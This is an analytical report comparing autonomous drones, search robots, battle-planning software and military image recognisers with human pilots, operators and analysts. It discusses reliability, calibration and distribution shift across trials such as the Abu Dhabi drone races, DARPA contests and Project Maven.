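In 2022, Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, became the first to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races (its developers published the result in 2023). It won several heats on an indoor track and set the fastest time, reaching about 22 metres a second. Swift had a stereo camera, which judges depth by comparing two images, and an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Its developers also used a motion-capture system, which tracks a drone's exact position from outside, to train the software that corrected Swift's position estimates. The races therefore did not show whether such a drone could win in a hall without motion-capture equipment.

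In a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, autonomous drones flew without any external positioning system. They all had the same hardware, with one forward-facing camera and an inertial measurement unit (IMU). Competitors had to complete two laps of an indoor course with 11 square gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. The best drones from the autonomous contest then raced the best human pilots in a knockout tournament.

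Bahnam and colleagues belong to the Delft team that won the contest. Their drone raced a different human world champion in each of three rounds. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, but neither opponent has a recorded time. The results reproduced in the paper include no times for the final. In a European Space Agency article (ESA, 2025), team member Robin Ferede says their drone "crossed the finish line first".

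The other machines did worse. Two of them lost their quarter-finals to people who took 24.07 and 23.06 seconds, six or seven seconds slower than the Delft drone. Neither machine has a recorded time, so a fairly slow human pilot could beat them by completing the course. ESA counted 14 autonomous entrants, including the Delft drone. The tournament is good evidence that the best autonomous drone could beat champions on that course, but little evidence of how a typical one would perform.

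Flying faster also made the drone less reliable. The Delft team trained several neural networks to fly it and named each after its fastest time, so M16 completed the course in about 16 seconds and M23 in about 23. M23 was the most reliable, finishing 38 of its 43 flights (88%), and the team attributes most of its failures to hardware or to development work. M17, which won the machines' time trial, finished five of its seven flights. It crashed in the other two because hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times the force of gravity. This made the readings useless, and the drone's estimate of its position drifted until it hit a gate.

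The team wrote software that detects these moments and substitutes the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone. M17 then completed all three of its flights, up from two of four before. This is encouraging, but a drone with a 50% chance of finishing each flight would also complete three in a row one time in eight.

Simulations of these flights predicted finishing times closely but crash rates poorly, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. The same problem affects any simulated estimate of a robot's failure rate when the failures begin with perception.

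In the next contest, in January 2026, the South Korean world champion MinChan Kim beat an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in a best-of-nine final. Each had won four heats when the drone struck a gate in the ninth and could not recover. Accounts differ on who was ahead at the time. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, says Kim was leading. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that he was behind and keeping clear of the drone's turbulence. If the second account is right, the drone was fast enough to win and lost only because it crashed.

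Nine heats are too few to rank the machine and the pilot. Evenly matched opponents would be level after eight heats 27% of the time, and a somewhat better machine or pilot could easily have produced the same score. The reasons for the machine's losses are more informative. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher at TII, told Khaleej Times that Kim had fallen and recovered, but her team's drone could not recover after a crash. She said that unfamiliar lighting could mislead the drone's camera and that air disturbed by another drone nearby could upset its sensors until it lost control.

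Other aircraft were a problem for autonomous drones in both 2025 and 2026. The Delft drone could not detect other aircraft in 2025. This did not hurt its performance against the human pilots, but in a race between four autonomous drones it flew into a slower one and came third. In a four-drone race in 2026, two drones clipped gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and one finished. TII researchers had already listed races that mix people and robots among the open problems in *On Your Own* (2025), along with reliable position estimates at extreme speeds.

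The 2026 final was only partly a like-for-like comparison, though the organisers describe it as one because the machine used a single camera, as a pilot does. The Delft drone of 2025 measured its acceleration a thousand times a second, while a pilot sitting in a chair can't feel any of the forces on a drone. But the pilot can recognise anything that appears in the picture. Kim saw the rival drone in front of him and said that it made him nervous.

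### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

Air combat adds an opponent who manoeuvres in response. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest of simulated dogfights between F-16 fighters armed only with guns. Software from a small company, Heron Systems, won the eight-team tournament and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none.

The simulation gave the software the enemy aircraft's exact position and movement at every moment, while the pilot had to look for the enemy through a virtual-reality headset. The software also favoured head-on gun attacks, which pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. The result is strong evidence that the software could aim and manoeuvre better than the pilot when it knew exactly where the enemy was. Because the software never had to find the enemy, the score does not measure how often it would lose sight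 of an enemy aircraft or attack a friendly one.

DARPA and the US Air Force later put software of this kind into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that a computer can fly while safety pilots sit in the cockpit. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Officials said the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights, but did not announce who won. The flights showed that learned software could fly a real fighter safely near another aircraft, but without a published score they can't show that it fought better than a person.

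Safety pilots can also affect the results by stepping in too early. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched off the tool before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. We can't tell from the flight whether he prevented an accident or a useful demonstration.

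### What a known course and a clear goal give the machine

The Delft drone shows how a machine benefits from a known course. Its camera takes 90 pictures a second. One neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate, and a program locates the gate's corners. The software already has a map of every gate's position, size and shape, so it can calculate the drone's position from the corners. It combines that estimate with the IMU readings, and a second, very small network turns the result into motor commands 500 times a second, which is more often than any pilot can make corrections by hand.

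Bahnam and colleagues describe a flight plan that contains a map of the gates, which the drone needs to calculate its position. The map did not have to be perfect, because the organisers forbade teams to measure the track precisely. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports, by contrast, that the drone managed without a preloaded map of the course.

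Because the drone had a map and a model of its own motion, it could keep flying when some of its camera images were unusable. On ten flights, interference from the camera cable spoiled between 8% and 75% of the images. The drone completed the course with half of its images corrupted. On the worst flight, it travelled more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through one gate and crashed into the next. It got that far only because the gates were where the map showed them, which can't be guaranteed for objects in a collapsed building.

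A clear goal matters because the flying network learned by trial and error in a simulator, where a formula scored each action. The formula rewarded getting through the course quickly and penalised crashing. Guido de Croon, the team's supervisor, told Live Science that this kind of learning takes something like millions of tries. Writing such a formula is fairly easy for a race, since everyone agrees who won. It would be much harder for a rescue, where a robot might have to choose between following a faint sound and finishing the search of a room. If the designers score those choices wrongly, practice will reinforce the wrong ones.

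ESA reports that the Delft team also fine-tuned its networks between runs of the final tournament. Human pilots practise too, but Bahnam and colleagues point out that people adapt easily to gates of a different shape without any training, while their own vision software relies heavily on rectangular gates. A fairer test of how each copes with surprise would change the gates overnight and let both sides fly through them once.

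Knowing the course helps a machine only when its software can also control the vehicle near its physical limits. Autonomous cars race on known circuits too, but *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison in Abu Dhabi in which the best one was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat. Lap times improved drastically the next season.

### Search missions with and without an operator

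Searching for survivors is much closer to working in an unstructured environment than racing is. DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, sent teams of robots into unfamiliar tunnels, underground city spaces and caves to find objects such as backpacks, drills and mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team scored a point when it identified an object correctly and reported its location to within five metres. A team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the highest score in the final and came second on the tie-breaker.

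*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) uses the CSIRO robots to measure what a human operator adds. Only 12 of its 16 missions compare the robots with and without an operator. The other four were earlier runs in natural caves in Queensland, each with an operator.

The 12 comparison missions took place over three days at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane, which had ramps, stairs, rocks, darkness, narrow gaps and dead ends. Each mission lasted 30 minutes and had 16 hidden objects. Three or four robots took part, some tracked and some four-legged Boston Dynamics Spots. In six missions, an expert operator could steer any robot, give it a destination or tell the whole team which areas to search first. In the other six, the operator started the robots but was not allowed to control their movements after that.

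| | With an operator | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first object | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from a detection to its review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Robot time per safety event | 563 min | 371 min |

The robots missed 16% of the objects when they worked alone and 6% when they had an operator, but the misses were not independent of one another. In one autonomous mission, a narrow gap made it hard for the robots to reach a whole section of the course, so a single navigation problem could cause several misses. In another, time ran out before two objects were classified. With only six missions in each condition, a couple of such incidents account for a good part of the difference.

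The safety figures are weaker still, because they differ by only one event. Robinson and colleagues counted three safety events in the autonomous missions and two in the others. They counted an event whenever an observer pressed a robot's emergency stop, and also included one fall in which nobody pressed it. They excluded an incident in an autonomous mission in which a robot entered the staging area and, by the operator's account, walked on another robot. They reasoned that someone should have closed off that area, which is a sensible way to judge the robot's decisions. But a measure of how often robots get into trouble in places nobody has prepared should include the incident, which would raise the autonomous count to four.

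In easier conditions the operator made little difference. On the third day's course, all the teams covered about the same amount of ground. In the last pair of missions, the robots found all 16 objects both with and without an operator, and they finished four minutes sooner without one. One operator said the robots had probably covered the course faster than he had.

Operators intervened when the map showed that the robots had overlooked a branch of the course, or that two robots were heading for the same area. They also guided robots through narrow gaps where the planning software kept stalling, and steered them away from rocks in which a Spot could trap a foot. Often they only wanted to save time, because a person with a joystick could drive faster than the software would. In one mission, the operator found an object by looking around a slightly inaccurate detection, and doubted that the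 robots could have scored it without him.

The operator steered by hand for about two minutes of a 30-minute mission on average. For 70% of the time, the robots acted by themselves on priorities that the operator had set. The operator's role was therefore mostly supervised autonomy, which meant deciding where the robots should look and leaving the driving to them.

Some interventions had little to do with what the robots were doing. One operator said he had wanted to step in more often because earlier robot troubles had put him in a bad mood, and another gave "panic" as the reason for switching to manual control. On an earlier cave run, operators who did not trust the autonomy took over and rolled robots onto their sides, damaging them. Watching the autonomous missions made both operators more willing to leave the robots alone. They were experts with experience of about 100 runs, so a less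 experienced person might help less, or do harm.

The operators always ran the mission with full control first and then watched the robots search the same course alone. They reviewed detections faster in the second mission, which may be partly because they had already seen where many of the objects were and partly because they had nothing else to do. This order probably made the robots working alone look better than they would have otherwise.

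"Alone" also needs qualifying. In all 12 missions, a safety observer followed each robot and could stop it, and the researchers had set up radio relays in advance because the robots could not decide where to put them. Most importantly, the operator checked every detection before it counted. The recognition software was set to report objects very readily, because it would otherwise have missed too many in an unfamiliar place, and the operator's check kept the many resulting false alarms out of the score. The missions therefore show how well robots explore without direction, but not how many errors they would make if they also had to decide for themselves what they had found.

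The Brisbane scores may not carry over to real disasters. In the earlier cave runs, the robots and an operator found 16 of 44 objects (36%) in hour-long missions, while in Brisbane the robots found 84% even without direction. The software had improved in between, the two sites differed in many ways, and the developers already knew the Brisbane site. Still, the score differed much more between the cave and the test site than between runs with and without an operator. Real disaster work also has no observer walking behind each robot with a stop button.

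The study provides fairly convincing evidence that a robot team still benefits from a human supervisor when the terrain is difficult. It was not designed to test whether the robots made fewer errors than people would have made in their place. No team of human searchers tried the course, so we don't know whether people would have missed any of the 16 objects in the dark or been injured on the rocks.

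### Machine-made battle plans

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH that gave people and machines the same desk task. DASH tests software that suggests plans to battle managers, the people who assign aircraft and weapons to targets. The machines are planning tools rather than robots, but an autonomous robot in a war would also have to choose a workable action under time pressure.

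The task in DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, was to choose the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one military team each had two weeks to build a software tool. Human staff using ordinary methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced 10 in roughly eight seconds. The software was therefore about 400 times as fast per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

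Some of the machine plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the series, told reporters that the errors were subtle. In an example he gave, reported by The War Zone, a plan assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without accounting for cloud and bad weather, which can block the sensor's view. He concluded that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, although he expected longer development to reduce the errors.

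The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favorable account. It states that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts could be true, since people also make unworkable plans. But the 90% figure is a prediction, and the change might have introduced other errors.

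The number of plans makes the errors matter more. The Department reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be flawed. A commander who needs one good plan would usually find one within two or three attempts, but would have to recognise that it was sound. Suppose a checker approves every valid plan and catches 80% of the flawed ones (an invented figure). About 8% of the approved plans would still be flawed, and if automation bias lowered the catch rate to 50%, the share would rise to about 18%. The software's speed is therefore much more useful when a person can recognise a bad plan quickly.

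In the DASH-3 experiment in September 2025, AI tools and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same problems, such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their base and protecting a disabled ship. Evaluators judged 48% of the human plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% of the plans from the best tool, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The people took about 19 minutes, and the tools were up to 90% faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, said his team saw no hallucinations, or output that the software had made up.

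The failure rate was 52% for people and 3% for the machine, but the machine's figure is for the best of six companies' tools, while the human figure covers all the human plans. Comparing the best machine with the typical person exaggerates the difference between machines and people in general. The article doesn't give scores for the other five tools or the number of plans judged. The best tool would be a reasonable choice for the Air Force to buy, but it would be useful to see whether it repeats its score on new problems, since the top performer in a single contest has usually had some luck.

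People had also done a good deal of work to prepare the data for the winning tool. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. The company behind the winning tool had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written descriptions into something its software could use. The human planners had to read the originals, and Ohlund said that they often forgot or misremembered what they had read. A machine's perfect memory is an advantage, but part of the 97% is due to the people who prepared the data, and there might be no time for that preparation during a war.

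The planners were also working outside their training. Most of them knew air operations, and the Air Force deliberately gave them problems that also involved ships and electronic signals. One was a junior airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. They used unclassified stand-ins for the systems and data they knew, and the organisers put them under pressure on purpose. The 48% figure is therefore useful for estimating how people perform in an unfamiliar crisis, but not how a trained staff performs its normal work. The tools were also new to such operations, as Breaking Defense points out, although their developers had prepared them for this exercise.

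Evaluators judged whether the plans looked workable, but nobody carried them out, so an enemy had no chance to respond. A plan that looks workable can still fail if, for example, the report of the target's position is an hour old. Generating plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how a decision becomes an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

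### The tasks that people had simplified

Judging by these trials, machines can control an aircraft better than very good pilots when their position and target are known. They still crash when another aircraft disturbs them or a sensor malfunctions, and the 2026 final suggests that people are better at recovering. Robots can search a moderately difficult course by themselves, but they miss less when a person occasionally redirects them. Planning software can search through options and keep track of constraints far better than a hurried person, provided someone has supplied the right constraints in a form it can use.

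In all of these trials, people had done much of the work of recognising things. The racing gates were identical and on the map. The simulation gave the dogfighting software its enemy's position, and the planning tools received targets already identified by people. In the search missions, a person decided whether each reported backpack was really a backpack. Soldiers and rescuers have to make these judgements as part of the job, and getting them wrong can mean missing a buried survivor or mistaking a farmer for a fighter, which are among the most serious errors they can make.

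The opponents were also fairly restricted in what they could do. Rival pilots tried to finish first, but the rules didn't allow them to put up false gates. Even the simulated dogfight had no decoys, jamming or friendly aircraft in the wrong place. The organisers had made perception the easiest part of the task, so the trials didn't test how the machine would cope with an opponent who attacked it.

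To answer the question more directly, organisers could send comparable teams of robots, remote operators and people on foot through the same unfamiliar site. Each team would have to decide for itself what it had found, and the organisers would count misses, false alarms, damaged robots and injuries separately. If the site stood for a battlefield, another team would hide the objects and lay decoys, and could change its tricks after each round. Such a trial would be expensive, and the danger that makes robots attractive would limit what organisers could ask the people on foot to do. Researchers can test recognition alone much more cheaply by showing people and machines the same images, then degrading them.

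## Tests of machine recognition when conditions change

Developers train recognition software on thousands of images that people have labeled. A training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its output mostly matches the labels. Nobody gives the network a rule for what a tank looks like, so it uses whatever patterns separated the labels in the training images. Some of these may have little to do with tanks, such as sandy ground behind them. Stein, Eker and colleagues call such patterns visual shortcuts in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026). Shortcuts work on new images that resemble the training images but can fail on others.

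### From pixels to a label and a confidence score

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. Early layers of the network respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these into larger shapes, such as wheels or a gun barrel. The result is a list of numbers that summarises the image. From this list the network calculates a score for every label it knows, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

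p(label) = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

If the scores are 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "tractor", the percentages are 84, 11 and 4. The program outputs "tank" with a confidence of 84%.

That figure is only a rescaled score, not the probability that the label is right. Doubling all three scores would raise it to 98% without changing the picture or the order of the labels. The percentages also have to add up to 100 across the listed labels, so a combine harvester would come out as a tank, a truck or a tractor, possibly with high confidence, unless the designers had added a way to reject unfamiliar objects.

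Distribution shift can make both the label and the confidence unreliable. Snow hides a vehicle's edges and changes the ground around it, a view from above shows the roof instead of the side, and smoke, battle damage or branches hide or remove parts the network relied on. The network's summary of the image then differs from anything in training, so the wrong label may get the highest score. Because the program calculates its confidence from the same summary, its confidence may not fall when the label is wrong.

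### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

The best-known comparison of soldiers and software comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later in satellite images. According to York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and that Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 84% and 60% figures and adds that the people were analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

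On these figures, the software made two and a half times as many errors as the analysts. But neither account gives the number of images, the false alarms, or the analysts' score in snow, which presumably makes tanks harder for people to recognise too. So we can conclude that Maven was much less accurate than the analysts in general, but not how much the gap widened in bad weather.

DeepLearning.AI's summary attributes part of the problem to training data that came mostly from deserts. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also had difficulty recognising Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately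 labelled images, so preparing it for each new landscape was slow.

Accounts of Maven's early accuracy conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a figure of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings, a week into the first combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The two figures may come from different places or measure different things. For example, software that found 80 of 100 people but also marked 100 rocks as people would have an 80% detection rate, even though 56% of its detections were wrong.

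Kraus also describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This single incident shows that a recogniser with a poor overall record can still detect something people miss, but nobody has published how often people saw something the algorithm missed.

These figures are now out of date. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the current system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. The software draws yellow boxes around possible targets, and people confirm or reject them. CSIS describes dramatic improvement in the system as a whole since 2024 but gives no recognition accuracy, so outsiders can't tell whether the software has caught up with the analysts. It is also unclear how many of the software's errors people catch. According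 to Kraus, one officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm, "Accept. Accept. Accept.", which could reflect good detections or automation bias.

### Ninety per cent sure and mostly wrong

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slant. When it then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

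The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so the test can't isolate the effect of the angle, although people usually attribute the result to it. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy in real conditions, but Simpson had described a test. The 90% was the program's confidence in its answers while it was getting most of them wrong, not its accuracy from the original view. Defense One gives no measured accuracy for that view and says only that the program did well.

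A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Testers can measure this by sorting the answers into bands of similar confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the expected calibration error:

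ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If all the answers in Simpson's test had a confidence of about 90%, the calibration error was 65 percentage points. A program that was right 25% of the time and reported 25% confidence would have no calibration error. It would still be bad at recognition, but its users would know not to rely on it.

Overstated confidence can lead a robot to act when it should ask a person to check. Suppose that acting on a wrong label does 5 units of harm, and the delay from asking does 1. The robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong, multiplied by 5, exceeds 1, which means whenever its confidence is below 80%. At a reported 90%, it acts without asking, with an expected harm of 0.5. But if it is right only 25% of the time, the real expected harm is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. If it had reported 25%, it would have asked, and the harm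 would have been 1. The overconfident report therefore makes the expected harm almost four times as large, even though the recogniser and the image are the same.

Raising the confidence threshold does little to reduce errors if wrong answers score as highly as right ones. Testers can correct the scores with labelled images from the new conditions, but those images are missing when a robot enters an unfamiliar place. Defense One notes that the problem is worse for armed forces than for makers of driverless cars, because pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to collect from every angle than pictures of pedestrians. People can be overconfident too, but the accounts of the Maven comparison don't include how sure the analysts were of their answers.

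### Simulated snow, real branches and three videos from Ukraine

More recent tests show in more detail what makes recognition fail. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, ran several of them using CLIP, a family of models that learn from images paired with text. CLIP converts a picture and a set of phrases, such as "a Leopard 2 tank", into lists of numbers and chooses the phrase whose numbers are closest to the picture's. It can therefore recognise types of vehicle without a special training set, which developers call zero-shot classification.

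*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, covering more and more of each picture with grey. Sometimes the grey formed solid bars, as if the vehicle stood behind posts, and sometimes it formed streaks to imitate rain or dots one to three pixels wide to imitate snow. A mid-sized model identified 81% of the uncovered vehicles. With about 80% of the picture covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points to about 59% when the grey formed bars, and by 60.2 points to about 21% when it formed rain.

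The pattern of the obstruction therefore mattered more than how much of the vehicle it hid. Solid bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle intact between them, while rain breaks up every piece. When the researchers mapped which parts of the image influenced one of the models, the influence had already begun to shift towards the background with rain over 20% of the picture.

Van Woerden and colleagues measured robustness by averaging a model's accuracy over all levels of cover, from 0% to 100%, and dividing by its accuracy on clear pictures. On this measure, extra training on military vehicles could appear harmful even when it slightly improved average accuracy. Training a new final layer for one model raised its clear-weather accuracy from 55.6% to 88.0%, while its robustness to snow fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying each pair of figures gives the average accuracy across all levels of snow,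 which was about 30% before the training and 32% after it. Robustness fell because clear-weather accuracy rose much more than this average. The danger is that someone would see the 88% clear-weather result and expect similar accuracy in a blizzard.

Larger models were more accurate on clear pictures and more robust. The best had 1.88 billion parameters, identified 88.5% of the clear pictures and was also the most robust. A small robot may lack the computing power to run a model that size, in which case developers compress it. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) classifies the failures of compressed models. One is "prior bias", in which the model gives an answer that does not depend on what is in the image but is plausible for that kind of scene, so a person reading it would have no reason to doubt it.

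Stein and colleagues tested a detector on 303 photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, a covering designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, labels them correctly and raises fewer false alarms. The detector scored 86.6 on uncovered vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones, even though most of the vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see. Its main difficulty was telling one type of vehicle from another. This is less serious than missing a tank, but it matters if the detector confuses an enemy vehicle with an ally's.

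The team then used image-editing software to paint artificial camouflage onto some of the training pictures. The score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, and performance on uncovered vehicles did not fall. Even drawing black bars across the training pictures raised the score on real camouflage to 62.6, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

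The score rose from 54.1 to 74.2 for branches but fell from 75.4 to 70.9 for multi-spectral camouflage, a drop small enough to be chance. The editing software had probably been trained on few pictures of this military material and drew it badly. Tuning the software on 14 pairs of images raised the score to 76.5. Using more of its pictures in training raised the score to 79.8, but performance across all types of camouflage then dropped. This method works best when the developers know which camouflage to expect and have at least a few pictures of it.

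Real footage can vary more than any of these experiments. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran the mid-sized CLIP model on vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. It only had to tell broad classes apart, such as trucks and self-propelled guns. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, so an average would describe none of them well. The researchers link the differences to video quality. Someone who had tested the model only on the first and third videos would have expected an error rate between 12% and 19%, but it was 55% on the second.

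In *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, Silva (2026) tested recognition on 84,835 images of vehicles in Brazil. Moving between surveillance footage and other pictures affected results more than the choice of network design did, so changing to another type of network may not help much.

Nobody can test every possible image, so the conditions in which a recogniser will fail are also difficult to list in advance. Alblas and colleagues tried to automate part of this work with software that groups test images by their surroundings and describes each group in words. In photographs of dogs, the software identified disturbances the researchers had deliberately added. In military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the method could speed up human inspection but not yet replace it.

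### The same pictures for people and machines

None of the TNO tests included people, so they measure how much machines' performance drops but not whether people's drops as much. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *LAION-C*. They reasoned that huge training sets of web pictures already include blur, noise and fog, so testing models on those distortions measures memory as much as adaptability. They therefore invented six strange distortions, including one that rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of tiny unrelated pictures and another that covers it with stickers.

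Nineteen students sorted the distorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two more seconds to answer, and earned a bonus for good scores. The researchers gave the same task to 58 vision models, and tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample.

| Distortion | Best person against best model |
|---|---|
| Mosaic, digital glitches | About equal |
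| Picture rebuilt from bent vertical lines | About equal; people ahead at the strongest level |
| Stickers, geometric shapes, checkerboard of light and dark | Model far ahead |

A few years earlier, people had done far better than machines on such tests. The result is good evidence against the claim that machine vision always fails when a picture is altered in an unfamiliar way.

The table is weaker evidence about robots in the field, partly because it shows the best of 58 models for each distortion. A robot's builder has to choose one model before knowing which distortion the robot will meet, and many of the models did much worse than the best. One large model that identified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures identified only 24.6% of those with stickers. After training on the distortions it reached 67.4%, so the pictures still contained information that the model had not learned to use.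 The people in the study were students with a few seconds per picture, and a trained analyst who can zoom in and look again might do better. The newest general-purpose models in the study date from 2024, so later ones may widen the machines' lead.

The machines also made different mistakes from the people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which is 1 if two observers are wrong on exactly the same pictures and 0 if their mistakes overlap no more than by chance. It ranged from 0 to 0.4 between people and machines.

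Making different mistakes is useful for a team of a person and a machine. Suppose each is wrong on 20 pictures in 100. At a consistency of 0, both are wrong on only 4 of them, so the person could correct 16 of the machine's 20 mistakes. At 0.4, they share about 10 mistakes and the person could correct the other 10. In practice, automation bias would probably reduce the number corrected in both cases. But a person supervising a robot that makes different mistakes can't predict them by asking what would confuse a human, and may trust the robot on a picture that looks easy.

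People also seem better at noticing that something is wrong with certain images. *DistortBench* (2026) tested whether three people and a range of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, could name how an image had been degraded. The people identified blur and rotation every time. They recognised the smeared look of heavy noise removal 83% of the time, against an average of 26% for the models. They did badly on some other distortions, identifying excessive colour only 25% of the time. Three people are a tiny sample, but the skill matters for a robot that has to decide whether to wipe its lens or stop relying on its camera.

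Naming an object is also easier than understanding a scene. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared models' descriptions of pictures with people's. The older models matched the lowest-ranked human descriptions on ordinary photographs but were significantly worse on scenes of complex social behaviour. The newer models, which build on large language models, still made recognition errors. The study used human descriptions as its standard of what was relevant, so it could rarely show that a model had noticed something people overlooked. Still, Sharkey's problem of telling a farmer with a rifle from a fighter is much more like interpreting scenes of people interacting than recognising pictures of boats and chairs.

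### Decoys, camouflage and altered objects

An opponent can cause distribution shift on purpose. Camouflage hides real objects and causes misses, while decoys imitate them and cause false alarms. An opponent can also alter an object so that software mislabels it but a person sees nothing odd. Van Woerden and colleagues note that earlier studies found CLIP more resistant than older models to some shifts, but still significantly less accurate when someone designed the disturbance to defeat it. Defense One treats Simpson's test as a warning about enemies who feed false data to recognition software, although the test involved no opponent.

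Simple decoys can work against recognition software. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, describes a US exercise in late 2020 in which an algorithm identified an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit. The inflatable was the intended target, so the software did what its users wanted, but the exercise also shows that a tank-shaped inflatable was enough to start the process that leads to a strike.

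Decoys and camouflage were made to fool people decades before software examined aerial photographs. Armies built dummy tanks in the Second World War, and they still paint their vehicles and cover them with nets partly because this works on human eyes. In Kraus's account, every human screener missed the man in the bushes. In Li and colleagues' laboratory, the best models handled pictures partly covered by stickers and shapes far better than the best person did. These cases can't show how often decoys fool people. A fair test would show the same decoys, mixed with real vehicles, to trained analysts and to software.

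A person's main advantage is that they can use evidence beyond the object itself. An analyst may wonder why a tank has left no tracks in the mud, or why it hasn't moved in a week. Software that examines only a cropped picture of the tank can't use such clues, and an analyst with ten seconds per picture won't use them either. Developers can, however, build systems that compare images over time. A decoy that fools one copy of a recogniser will also tend to fool every other copy in the same conditions, whereas one analyst may spot what another missed.

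### Heat and radar

Some of these problems disappear if the robot doesn't depend on visible light. A thermal camera forms an image from the heat that objects give off, so it works in darkness and often through thin smoke. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, which pass through cloud, dust and most smoke. These sensors can be far better than the unaided eye at finding a warm person in a dark building or a metal vehicle under cloud.

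Maven's radar data let it see through cloud, but DeepLearning.AI's summary is wrong to say the same of its infrared data. Thick cloud blocks infrared, as in the flawed battle plan that Major General Claude described. A thermal camera may also miss a vehicle that has stood overnight with its engine off, because the vehicle can be no warmer than the ground, and it cannot detect a person behind ordinary window glass.

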